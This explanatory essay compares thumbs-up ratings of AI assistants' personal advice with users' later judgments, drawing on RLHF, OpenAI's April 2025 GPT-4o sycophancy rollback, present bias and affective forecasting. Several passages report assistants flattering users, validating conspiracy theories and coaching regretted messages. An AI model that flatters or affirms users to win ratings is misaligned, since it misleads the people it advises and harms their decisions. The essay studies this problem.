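# In-the-moment ratings versus retrospective endorsement of AI assistant advice

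## What a rating at the end of a chat measures, and what a later judgment measures

Many people now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for advice about health, work and relationships. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, use consumer surveys and usage data to estimate that up to 20% of users regularly ask for personal advice. Developers mostly learn what users think of the advice from in-the-moment ratings, which users give during the conversation or just after it, before anyone knows the consequences. A retrospective endorsement is the user's judgment, after acting or having time to reflect, that the advice was good to receive or to follow. The two can disagree, which matters because companies train assistants partly on in-the-moment ratings and have little information about retrospective endorsement.

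An invented case helps distinguish the possible measurements. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, lists preparing for "a tough conversation with my boss" among its good uses in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). Suppose that on a Monday evening Ruth asks an assistant whether to confront her manager, who has presented her analysis to the board as his own. The assistant recommends a private talk, suggests that she bring two dated emails, and drafts an opening sentence. Ruth taps the thumbs-up. On Thursday she has the talk, more or less as drafted. That morning the manager had learned that his budget was about to shrink, which neither Ruth nor the assistant could have known. He takes the talk badly and within two weeks moves her off the project. Three weeks after the chat, a researcher sends Ruth a follow-up survey, which questions the same users a second time.

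| What the researcher measures | Question | Earliest time of an answer | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How good was the reply? | End of the chat | Thumbs-up |
| Intention to follow | Will you do it? | End of the chat | Yes |
| Advice-following | Did you do it? | After the talk | Yes, with small changes |
| Outcome | What happened? | Days or weeks after the talk | She lost the project |
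| Regret | Do you wish you had decided differently? | After the decision | No |
| Retrospective endorsement | Was the advice good to receive or follow? | After acting, or after time to reflect | Yes |
| Well-being | How have you been lately? | Any time, though a change needs an earlier reading | Worse than a month ago |

When Ruth taps the thumbs-up, only her satisfaction and her intention bear on the advice, because the rest has yet to happen. Later, she is disappointed, in that she wishes the talk had gone better, but she has no regret, which would mean wishing she had decided differently. Regret also differs from endorsement, which concerns the advice rather than her decision. If the assistant had told her to wait a week and she had gone in the next morning, she might regret the decision and still think the advice excellent.

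Ruth's answers describe good advice followed by bad luck, but terrible advice can also turn out well by luck. If the assistant had told her to denounce the manager in front of the whole team, and the company had dismissed him that week for an unrelated reason, she might have ended up better off.

People can also rate an adviser highly without the advice changing their decision. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to make a donation decision with real incentives after talking with a chatbot, talking with another person, or getting no advice. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. This is a narrow test because it covers only a single donation.

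Satisfaction with advice also differs from the intention to follow it, although a user reports both in the same minute. Luettgau and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 2,302 UK residents, who talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time, and answered further questions two to three weeks later. Participants who said at the end of the chat that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report later that they had. Their ratings of the advice's value did not detectably help predict whether they reported following it once intention was accounted for, but perceived value may still matter by influencing intention.

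About three quarters of the participants who received personal advice said they had followed it, yet at follow-up their well-being was no better than that of a control group who had chatted about hobbies. The follow-up also included the question "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" This is close to retrospective endorsement but not the same, since Ruth would answer no and still call the advice good.

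Users who are harmed by an assistant's advice do not always regret following it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for signs that users had adopted false beliefs or acted against their own values. In one group of about 50 instances, users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and frequently came back with regret, some of it immediate. In another group of about 50, users took up conspiracy theories that Claude had validated and acted on them, losing money and damaging relationships, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret. The method could detect only what users disclosed in the same conversation, so it gives little indication of how common either pattern is. A lack of regret could mean either that the advice was good or that the user has not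 yet found out that it was bad.

A thumbs-up from Ruth on Monday evening combines her reaction to what she can already see in the reply with a guess about what will happen on Thursday. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier psychology to argue that immediate judgments rely on salient cues such as fluency and coherence, while reflective ones can take account of outcomes, opportunity costs and longer-term goals. The later judgment may not be better, though, because hindsight has its own distortions.

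### How ratings become training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a model to produce answers that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. By the time it starts, developers have already trained the language model on a very large collection of text and then on examples of good answers. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
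2. A person marks the better one.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices by giving each answer a score.
4. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The third step rests on a simple formula, which Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, give in their account of how Meta trains its social chat characters. If answer A has the score *r*(A) and answer B the score *r*(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

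1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. In Meta's version, each score depends on the answer, the instructions the model received and the conversation up to that point. Nothing that happens afterwards affects the score, so the reply would have scored the same if Ruth's talk had gone brilliantly.

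The people who choose in the second step are often paid annotators. An annotator who compares two replies to Ruth will never sit down with her manager, so they can't judge later how the advice turned out. Real users can, but developers also collect immediate reactions from them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model for the Meta AI chatbot that learns from "Love" reactions, which a user gives by pressing and holding on a reply. Its training set held a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation and a yes-or-no label for the reaction. Nie and colleagues tried several such signals, including thumbs-up, thumbs-down and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering and relied mainly on annotators' preferences. The only user signals they ended up using were thumbs-up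 and continuation, which helped them select training examples.

Immediate ratings leave out a lot, but users can give them with one tap, so a popular product collects enormous numbers of them. Each rating also applies to a single reply, so developers know exactly which text to make more or less likely. Ruth's answer three weeks later has neither advantage. Somebody has to contact her again, some users will not respond, and by then her opinion reflects the manager's temper and her own delivery as well as the chat.

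Gebreegziabher and colleagues built a browser extension, BITE, to collect later judgments as well as immediate ratings. After a chat about travel, for example, it asks for a rating, watches for a related event such as a booking confirmation by email, and then asks whether the user would now rate the chat differently. In two weeks with eight participants, it captured 182 conversations and 71 later reflections. Watching people's inboxes and browsing raises privacy problems, and the extension keeps browsing data on the user's own machine unless the user agrees to share it. Immediate ratings can be collected in far greater numbers, such as a million "Love" labels, which mostly explains why current practice relies on them.

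Sharma and colleagues note that developers now also train models on synthetic data generated from written specifications of how a model should behave, though human feedback remains central. They also note the best-known side effect of human feedback, sycophancy, which is an assistant's tendency to affirm the user's views or actions whether or not they merit it. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the assistant then learns to agree. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the result as responses that exploit quirks in human evaluators "to look preferable" without being any better.

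Chatbots are prone to sycophancy when people ask them for advice. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), a news report on research led by Myra Cheng and published in *Science*, says that chatbots tended to side with people who asked about personal matters, even when those people described harmful or illegal behaviour. Rates vary by assistant and subject. Anthropic's automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage Simon Willison quoted on his weblog in May 2026.

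In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 participants spent three weeks discussing personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or with none. Participants still tended to prefer friends and family to AI for advice, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. Feeling understood, finding the conversations helpful and being in a better mood statistically explained this small effect; greater certainty did not. If thumbs-up ratings work similarly, many of them reflect whether users felt heard.

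### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The standard example of giving such signals too much weight is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By 27 April OpenAI had decided that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On 28 April it began a full return to the earlier version, which took about a day.

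The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The checks before release had mostly looked fine. In A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare the results, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' ratings and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

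In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that "we focused too much on short-term feedback". This is good evidence that favourable immediate ratings can accompany a model its maker judges unfit for release. It is weaker evidence about retrospective endorsement, because OpenAI gave no estimate of how much the thumbs data contributed relative to the other changes, and did not report asking users who had acted on the model's advice what they now thought of it. User feedback was also among the signals that alerted the company over that weekend, so early reactions were not uniformly misleading.

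In May, OpenAI committed to testing for sycophancy before release and to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. In August, it said it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

### Two explanations of a gap

Suppose instead that Ruth had thought the advice was bad three weeks later. Apart from bad luck, there are two main explanations for why she liked it on Monday.

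One is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is felt now, so that preferences reverse as a moment arrives or passes. Ruth was angry and the assistant took her side. That evening, she gave the relief more weight than the trouble she could clearly see coming on Thursday. Gebreegziabher and colleagues cite this kind of inconsistency over time to argue that immediate judgments may not match later ones.

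The other is misprediction. Ruth gave Thursday fair weight but was wrong about what would happen (she expected an apology) or how she would feel (she expected to be proud of having spoken up). Psychologists call the prediction of future feelings affective forecasting. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains RLHF's failures by misprediction of outcomes, using a formal model that separates foresight from hindsight. It points out that the assistant's reply can shape what the user expects. Training on the user's rating then favours replies that make the future look better than it will be.

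The two explanations imply different remedies. Showing Ruth an honest forecast of the manager's reaction before she rated the reply should lower her rating if she had mispredicted that reaction. It would have much less effect if her rating came from relief, because she already knew the downside.

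## Present bias: preferring what feels better now

Suppose the assistant could have given Ruth either of two replies on Monday evening. A candid reply would tell her that the manager behaved badly, but that she had also passed up two chances to put her name on the analysis. This would be unpleasant to read on Monday but would help her on Thursday. A flattering reply would tell her that she was entirely in the right. She would enjoy reading it, but it would leave her too angry to handle the talk well. Which reply she prefers may depend on when someone asks her.

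Economists usually describe present bias with a formula that Phelps and Pollak proposed in 1968. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied this kind of discounting to saving, and O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, applied it to procrastination and temptation. Write *u*₀ for how good or bad a person feels now, *u*₁ for how she will feel one period later, and so on. The value she puts on the whole sequence today is

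*U* = *u*₀ + β(δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + δ³*u*₃ + …).

Economists model present bias with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, also called the β-δ model. The model gives full weight to what a person feels now. It multiplies the value of everything later by β, which is below 1 if she is present-biased, and also by δ once for each period she waits.

The factor δ stands for ordinary impatience. It can't cause reversals, because an extra day's wait shrinks a reward by the same proportion whether the wait starts today or next year. The reversals come from β, which lowers the value of every later reward relative to one available now. Someone with a β of 0.6 and a δ close enough to 1 to ignore, offered $10 today or $12 tomorrow, values the $12 at only $7.20 and takes the $10. If the choice is between $10 in a year and $12 in a year and a day, β applies to both. She values them at $6 and $7.20 and prefers to wait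 for the $12, but when the year is up, she will want the $10.

The same arithmetic applies to Ruth's two replies. Suppose the candid one is worth −2 to her now and +3 later, and the flattering one is worth +1 now and −1 later, again with β = 0.6 and δ = 1.

| Reply | Now | Later | Judged in the moment | Judged in advance | Undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | −2 | +3 | −2 + 0.6 × 3 = −0.2 | 0.6 × (−2 + 3) = 0.6 | 1 |
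| Flattering | +1 | −1 | 1 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.6 × (1 − 1) = 0 | 0 |

If someone asks Ruth on Sunday what sort of reply she would like the next day, she chooses a candid one, but on Monday she prefers a flattering one. She has learned nothing in between and has the same accurate expectations about Thursday on both days.

Economists built the model for choices, in which a person gets what she picks, but Ruth's thumbs-up doesn't change a reply she has already read. To apply the model to ratings, we must also assume that in-the-moment ratings track discounted utility, so that Ruth gives the higher rating to whichever reply has the higher value in the "in the moment" column. She might not, because people can enjoy a reply and still rate it low, particularly if they are asked whether it was useful rather than whether they liked it. The last column matches her retrospective endorsement only if,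 looking back, she gives Monday evening and Thursday equal weight.

### People who know their own bias and people who don't

O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish two kinds of present-biased people. A sophisticated person knows that she will be just as biased next week as she is today. A naive person is equally biased but wrongly believes that she will be unbiased from tomorrow on.

Naive people put off tasks with immediate costs because they expect to do them later. Sophisticated people, who foresee their own present bias, are less prone to this, but their foresight can make them more likely to give in when the reward comes first. Someone who expects to give in next week anyway has little reason to hold out today. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that even a small present bias can severely harm naive people when costs are immediate and sophisticated people when rewards are. A flattering reply is an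 immediate reward, so if Ruth is sophisticated and expects to seek sympathy by Wednesday anyway, she has little reason not to ask for it on Monday.

Ruth could also try to restrict her own later choices. Laibson points out that people with such preferences have a motive to do this, and he analyses an asset whose owner must start the sale one period before the money arrives, so it can't pay for an impulse. Ruth could write a standing instruction on Sunday telling the assistant to point out her mistakes even when she is upset. This would be a weak restriction, since she could delete it in seconds on Monday. A naive Ruth would never write it, because she expects to want candour on Monday too. Her naivety is also an error of prediction, but about what she will choose rather than how the advice will turn out.

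### Snacks, films and DVDs

*Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) clearly demonstrates present bias in an everyday choice between snacks. The researchers offered employees at banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam a free snack to be delivered in a week. The employees chose in advance among apples, bananas, chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. A week later, the researchers returned at the agreed hour and let everyone choose again. They did not reveal that it was an experiment, and when people asked, they denied knowing the first choices.

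Of the 200 participants, 101 chose an unhealthy snack in advance and about 166 chose one on the spot. About 70 of the 99 people who had ordered fruit switched to chocolate, crisps or nuts, while about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. Many participants felt that they ought to take what they had ordered, so the count may understate how many were tempted.

Failure to foresee hunger can't explain the shift from fruit to junk food in groups whose hunger was the same at both choices. Some participants made both choices just after lunch and others made both in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry, so they could judge their future appetite by their present one. The unhealthy share still rose from 26% to about 70% in the after-lunch group and from 78% to about 92% in the late-afternoon group. Prediction errors did appear elsewhere in the experiment, since people who were hungry when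 they ordered chose more junk food even for a time when they would be full. Another possible explanation for the shift is that people ordered fruit for the following week as an easy way to look sensible in front of a stranger.

Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) found a similar result with films in *Mixing Virtue and Vice*. People made real choices between highbrow and lowbrow films, picking either several at once or one at a time. Those who picked several at once, and so would watch most of them later, chose more highbrow films. A second experiment found the same kind of difference when people chose between lottery tickets that paid out instantly and tickets for a later prize draw. This is weaker evidence for present bias than the snack choices, because people who choose several things together also like to mix them, as the researchers predicted and found. A taste for variety might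 lead someone to include a highbrow film without any change in how much weight they give to the present.

Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for the same behaviour outside the laboratory. Their data covered 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers over four months of 2006 at Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers paid a flat monthly fee to keep three discs at home for as long as they liked. Each kept a ranked list of films, and whenever a disc came back, Quickflix posted the next available one. Customers therefore chose films in advance when they ranked the list, then chose again among the discs at home when they wanted to watch something.

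To distinguish films people felt they should watch from films they wanted to watch, the researchers used ratings from 145 American volunteers, who had scored films on both scales, and subtracted each film's "want" score from its "should" score. The same customer kept "should" films significantly longer than "want" films. Customers were also more likely to return two films in the reverse of the order they had rented them if the first was more of a "should" film than the second. This raised the probability of a reversal by 1.3%, from a baseline of 12%.

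This effect is small, and the company recorded when customers returned discs, not when they watched them. Customers may also have been sensibly saving demanding documentaries for evenings when they had the energy. Milkman and colleagues answer that as the same customers gained experience, the extra time they kept "should" films shrank, which would be odd if the delay had been a good idea. If they are right, people can learn to correct for present bias. This may be harder to learn with advice, because a customer can see an unwatched documentary at home, while a user who enjoyed a flattering reply may never find out what a candid one would have told her.

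All three studies compare a choice made in advance with a choice made at the moment of consumption. In none of them did researchers follow up a week later to ask participants whether they were glad they had chosen the chocolate. Participants might not say they would have preferred the apple. In *When Virtue Is a Vice*, Keinan and Kivetz (2008) report that regrets about self-indulgence fade dramatically with time, and that passing up indulgences can lead to strong regrets later. Participants' answers might therefore depend on whether they are asked after a week or after ten years.

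### How strong the bias is

The example with Ruth used a β of 0.6 because it makes the reversal easy to see. The flattering reply is better by 3 points now and the candid one by 4 points later, so Ruth prefers the flattering reply on Monday only if 3 is more than 4β, that is, if β is below 0.75. Most estimates of β are well above that.

Traditional experiments offer people sums of money on different dates, like the $10 and $12 above, and careful versions find little present bias. One explanation is that someone who receives $10 today may not spend it until next month, so the payment date reveals little about when she will enjoy it. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, therefore compared money with tedious work, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters. Participants divided the work between two dates in advance, then chose again when the first date arrived, and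 the second time they postponed more of it than they had planned. The estimated β was about 0.97 for money and about 0.9 for work. Participants who showed more present bias about work were also more likely to want a way to commit to their earlier plan.

Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) meta-analyzed 220 estimates of present bias from 28 articles on experiments in which people divide a budget between an earlier and a later date. On average people were present-biased, but the estimates varied a lot, mainly depending on whether the reward was money or something else. That difference shrank once they corrected for selective reporting, since researchers appear somewhat more likely to report results that show present bias.

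Reading a reply is more like doing a task or eating a snack than receiving a payment, because the pleasure or annoyance is immediate. The figure for work is therefore probably the better guide, although none of these experiments measured reactions to flattery. With a β of 0.9, Ruth's candid reply scores −2 + 2.7 = 0.7 on Monday and the flattering one scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so she gives the higher rating to the candid reply, which will serve her better.

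More generally, a β of 0.9 reverses her preference only when the extra pleasure now is worth between 90% and 100% of the extra benefit later. These are close calls, where she loses at most a tenth of the later benefit by choosing wrongly. Many of the Amsterdam employees may have been nearly indifferent between an apple and a Mars bar, which would explain how a modest bias could change so many choices. A reward model trained on millions of ratings could still learn to favour flattery in close calls. But if β for ratings is near 0.9, present bias alone is a poor explanation for users who love advice that badly hurts them. Either some of them were wrong about what would happen, or present bias is much stronger for flattery than for transcribing Greek letters.

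### When a company sees only what users do

Developers also learn from behaviour, such as whether a user keeps talking. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how present bias and similar conflicts can mislead a company that relies on behaviour, even if it only wants to make its users happy. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

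Their model concerns a feed of posts or videos. The user has two sides, which the researchers call system 1 and system 2. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise system 2 decides, looking ahead and taking into account that system 1 will sometimes take over again. System 2 also decides whether to open the feed in the first place. Four quantities settle what happens:

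- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, which the researchers call moreishness.

A visit has two phases. In the first, system 2 is getting something out of the feed. This lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of *v* − *W*. Once system 2 has had enough, the user stays for as long as system 1 keeps biting, which adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each at a cost of *W*. Therefore

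expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away. The table shows the calculation for *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1, using illustrative numbers.

| Content | Items the user wanted | Items she didn't want | Session length | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
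| Holds her interest longer (*q* = 0.83, *p* = 0) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| More moreish (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0.5) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| As moreish as she will put up with (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0.71) | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

The company can measure session length but not benefit. In both the second and third rows, it sees session length rise from 5 to 6, although one change helped the user and the other hurt her. If it keeps making the feed more moreish because sessions keep getting longer, it ends up in the last row, where sessions are as long as they can be and the user gains nothing. If it goes any further, she quits, which surprises the company because sessions had only ever grown longer.

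Kleinberg and colleagues allow that moreish content may also be more valuable, in which case engagement and benefit rise together, but only up to a point. An assistant's warm tone could work this way if it gets Ruth to read the unwelcome paragraph. They also prove that engagement can be misleading even when content isn't moreish, if it takes longer to give users what they came for. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. An assistant that stretches a simple answer over ten turns would have the same effect.

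Meta's signal of whether a user continued the conversation within ten minutes has this ambiguity. A user may continue because the advice is useful, because the flattery is hard to resist or because the assistant still hasn't answered the question. The model fits a chat less well than a feed because it treats items as independent, while each reply in a conversation depends on what came before. It is also purely theoretical and uses no data from any platform. Finally, it assumes that system 2's preferences are the user's real ones, which is a disputed view of whose judgment has authority.

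Kleinberg and colleagues propose surveying users, among other remedies. Surveys produce far less data than behaviour does, so a company could use them to check where longer sessions go with higher satisfaction, and rely on session length only there. It could also ask users how long they had meant to spend and compare that with how long they spent. Both methods suit a feed, because by the end of a session the user has already spent the time and can judge whether it was worth it. With advice, many of the downsides are still to come, so if Ruth were surveyed on Monday evening, she could say that she had talked to the assistant for longer than she meant to, but not whether the advice was worth having.

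## Affective forecasting: mispredicting how a decision will feel

Ruth could give Thursday its full weight on Monday evening and still misjudge the advice, because she has to guess how she will feel on Thursday. People usually know whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant, but they tend to overestimate how intense their reaction will be and how long it will last. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective forecasting*, call this the impact bias and give two causes for it.

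Focalism is the tendency to underestimate how much other events will influence one's thoughts and feelings. When Ruth imagines the month after a disastrous talk, she pictures her manager's face but not her sister's visit or the broken boiler, which will take up much of her attention.

The other cause is that people don't foresee how quickly they will cope. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) uses the term "psychological immune system" for the many ways in which people make bad news bearable, such as finding excuses or deciding that they never wanted the thing they lost. Immune neglect is the failure to account for these defences when predicting one's feelings. If the manager moves Ruth off the project, she may decide within a week that it was doomed anyway. She can't foresee this on Monday, partly because rationalisations work best when people don't recognise them. The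 defences act only on bad feelings, so immune neglect should make people overestimate their distress but not their joy, whereas focalism should make them overestimate both.

### Breakups, tenure and an election

Gilbert and colleagues compared forecasts with experience in six studies. In the first, 532 students at the University of Texas rated their general happiness from 1 to 7. Those who had never been through a breakup predicted that their happiness would average 3.89 two months after one. Students whose relationships had ended within the past two months reported 5.42, slightly above the forecasters' own happiness at the time, 5.27. Forecasts about starting a relationship were much more accurate. Single students predicted 5.79 for six months into a new relationship, and students in relationships of up to six months reported 5.91.

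The second study concerned tenure, a permanent academic post. Assistant professors predicted an average happiness of 3.42 for the first five years after being denied tenure. Former colleagues whom the university had turned down within the past five years reported an average of 4.71, but there were only seven of them. The assistant professors also expected to be somewhat happier in the first five years after getting tenure than recent recipients were.

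In both studies, one group made the forecasts and another had the experience. The students who had never had a breakup may have avoided one because they would have taken it harder than others. The third study dealt with this problem by questioning the same people twice. In 1994, a researcher asked 57 voters leaving a polling station in Texas how happy they would be in a month if their candidate for governor lost. A month later, she reached 25 of them by phone. Supporters of the loser, Ann Richards, had predicted a happiness rating of 4.07 but reported 5.33. They also thought better of the winner, George W. Bush, than they had expected to, although he had not yet taken office.

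Across these three studies, the overestimate was moderately large for bad events (a correlation of about 0.4) and close to zero for good ones (between 0.02 and 0.12). Immune neglect would produce this difference, but so would a general tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains, as Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge.

They therefore ran experiments in which some bad news was easier to explain away. In one, students learned that they had the dullest of three personality types. Some heard that a computer program had classified them, and others that two experienced clinicians had. The researchers assumed that the computer's verdict would be easier to dismiss. Five minutes later, among students with a high opinion of themselves, those in the computer group rated their happiness at 5.31 and those in the clinician group at 3.80. Students who only predicted their reactions did not expect the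 computer's verdict to hurt less. The result is fragile because some groups had only five people.

If this finding holds for chatbots, Ruth will get over an assistant's criticism sooner than she expects. But a chatbot in 2026 may have more authority than a computer program had in the 1990s. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants found chatbots more rational and trustworthy than human advisers, which could make chatbots' criticism harder to dismiss.

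### Final choices and open ones

People also fail to foresee what will help them come to like a decision. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) ran a free photography course at Harvard. Each student took pictures that meant something to them, printed two and gave one up. Some could swap the prints within the next few days, while for others the choice was final. A separate group of students predicted that the chance to swap would make no difference to how much they liked the print they kept.

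Students whose choice was final grew fonder of their print, relative to the other one, than students who could still swap. Only one student swapped, and the researchers left her out of the analysis. The difference between the groups remained about a week later, after the deadline for swapping had passed. Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people who can still change their minds keep looking for flaws, whereas people who are stuck with something set about liking it.

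Students might also have chosen more carefully when they knew the choice was final, so in a second experiment the researchers let people choose between two art posters and only then told them whether they could exchange their choice. Fifteen minutes later, those who couldn't exchange their poster ranked it about 0.7 of a place higher out of nine than they had before, while those who could ranked theirs almost the same. Gilbert and Ebert then described both versions to 89 other students and asked which they would rather take part in. Two thirds picked the version with exchanges, in which participants had ended up less satisfied.

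The options an assistant can recommend often differ in whether the user can reverse them. Suppose Ruth is thinking of leaving her manager's team, and the assistant can recommend either a permanent transfer or a three-month trial. If she is like most of the Harvard students, she will prefer the trial when she gets the advice, but the permanent transfer might leave her happier with her new team. No experiment described here tested this with an assistant's advice, and findings about posters may not apply to jobs. Gilbert and Ebert also note that being able to change one's mind is valuable when the consequences are unclear and a dreadful mistake is possible, which is often when people ask for advice.

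Their findings also make later satisfaction harder to interpret. The students who couldn't swap liked their photographs more, even though the photographs were no better. Ruth might likewise come to approve of bad advice if she can't undo what she did.

### Regret

People can also overpredict regret. In *Looking forward to looking backward*, Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues (2004) report that students overestimated how much more regret they would feel after nearly winning a contest than after clearly losing it. Subway passengers similarly overestimated how much more regret and self-blame they would feel after nearly catching a train than after missing it by a wide margin. The researchers suggest that people are better at avoiding self-blame than they realise. People who make sacrifices to avoid future regret may therefore be doing so unnecessarily.

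Later results are mixed. In *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, people overpredicted their regret after a negotiation unexpectedly failed, but students whose marks were better than expected slightly underpredicted theirs. In *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined* (Fernandez-Duque and Landers, 2008), participants lost a pricing game by a narrow or a wide margin and underpredicted their regret, the opposite of the subway study's result. The losses in these experiments were small. Someone who has sent her manager a furious email may find it harder to avoid self-blame than someone who has missed a train.

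People who overestimate how much advice will upset them may at first rate good advice poorly. Suppose Ruth gets the candid reply on Monday, expects to feel humiliated for the rest of the week and taps the thumbs-down. By Wednesday she has got over it and is using the reply to plan what she will say, so her retrospective endorsement is more favourable than her in-the-moment rating. A developer who trained only on in-the-moment ratings would discourage candour that some users would later be grateful for.

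Overestimating future regret can also make bad advice look good. If the assistant tells Ruth that she will never forgive herself for staying silent, and she believes it, she may give a high rating to a plan for a confrontation, even though she would have been happier staying silent.

The regret people do feel may also rest on a mistake. In *The One That Got Away*, participants were more likely to feel regret when they did not find out how the option they had turned down would have performed. The suggested reason is that people choosing among many uncertain options tend to overrate the one they almost chose. People who follow advice usually don't find out how the alternative would have gone either. Ruth will never learn what would have happened if she had waited a week, so she can imagine that it would have gone beautifully.

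### How much of the bias comes from the question

Suppose a researcher asks Ruth to predict how happy she will be in general three weeks after a failed talk. Because she has just been discussing the talk, she may instead predict how she will feel about it. Three weeks later, the researcher asks how happy she is in general, without mentioning the talk, and Ruth considers her whole life. Her two answers could differ even if she predicted her feelings about the talk perfectly.

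Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argue in *Accuracy and Artifact* that this kind of misunderstanding accounts for part of the impact bias. They hypothesize that people can accurately predict how intensely they will feel about an event, but seem worse at it than they are because they misread a question about their feelings in general. The Texas election study is open to this objection because the researcher who phoned the voters asked about their general happiness without mentioning the earlier interview.

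Wilson and Gilbert (2013) objected in *The impact bias is alive and well* that the meta-analysis in *Accuracy and Artifact* left out many studies that contradicted its claim, classified studies with a faulty scheme, merged conditions designed to have opposite effects and miscoded some results. Levine and colleagues replied in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern stayed the same with or without the exclusions and changes Wilson and Gilbert wanted.

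The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Wilson and Gilbert describe the dispute as mainly about the initial intensity of feelings, and Levine and colleagues allow that people may overestimate how long feelings last. Gilbert and colleagues had also considered the wording of the question in 1998, arguing that someone who fails to realise she won't be thinking about an event a month later has made a real mistake about her future, called focalism. The personality experiment avoided the problem by measuring happiness after five minutes, when nobody could have forgotten the verdict.

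Ruth's general happiness after the talk matters a lot to her decision whether to have it. If she exaggerates how much the talk would reduce that happiness, she may avoid a talk that would have done her little harm. In-the-moment ratings and retrospective endorsements, however, are both judgments of the advice rather than of general happiness. If Levine and colleagues are even partly right, the large errors in studies of general happiness therefore overstate how much misprediction will make the two judgments differ.

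### Telling misprediction from present bias

Gilbert and Ebert distinguish foolish choices whose bad consequences people foresee, such as smoking, from those whose bad consequences they don't, such as marrying for money. Present bias can explain the first kind and misprediction the second. Researchers can try to tell the two explanations apart by giving users accurate information about the consequences before they rate the advice. This information should matter much more to users who have mispredicted than to those who are present-biased.

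In the earlier example, the candid reply is worth −2 to Ruth now and +3 later, and the flattering one is worth +1 now and −1 later. Suppose she wrongly expects the candid reply to be worth only +1 later, because she thinks she will still feel hurt on Thursday. The table shows how she would score the replies with and without present bias, again assuming that her ratings follow these scores.

| Ruth's problem | Candid reply, before information | Candid reply, after information | Flattering reply | Which she prefers after information |
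|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misprediction (β = 1) | −2 + 1 = −1 | −2 + 3 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | Candid |
| Present bias (β = 0.6) | −2 + 0.6 × 3 = −0.2 | −0.2 | 1 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4 | Flattering |
| Both | −2 + 0.6 × 1 = −1.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 | Flattering |

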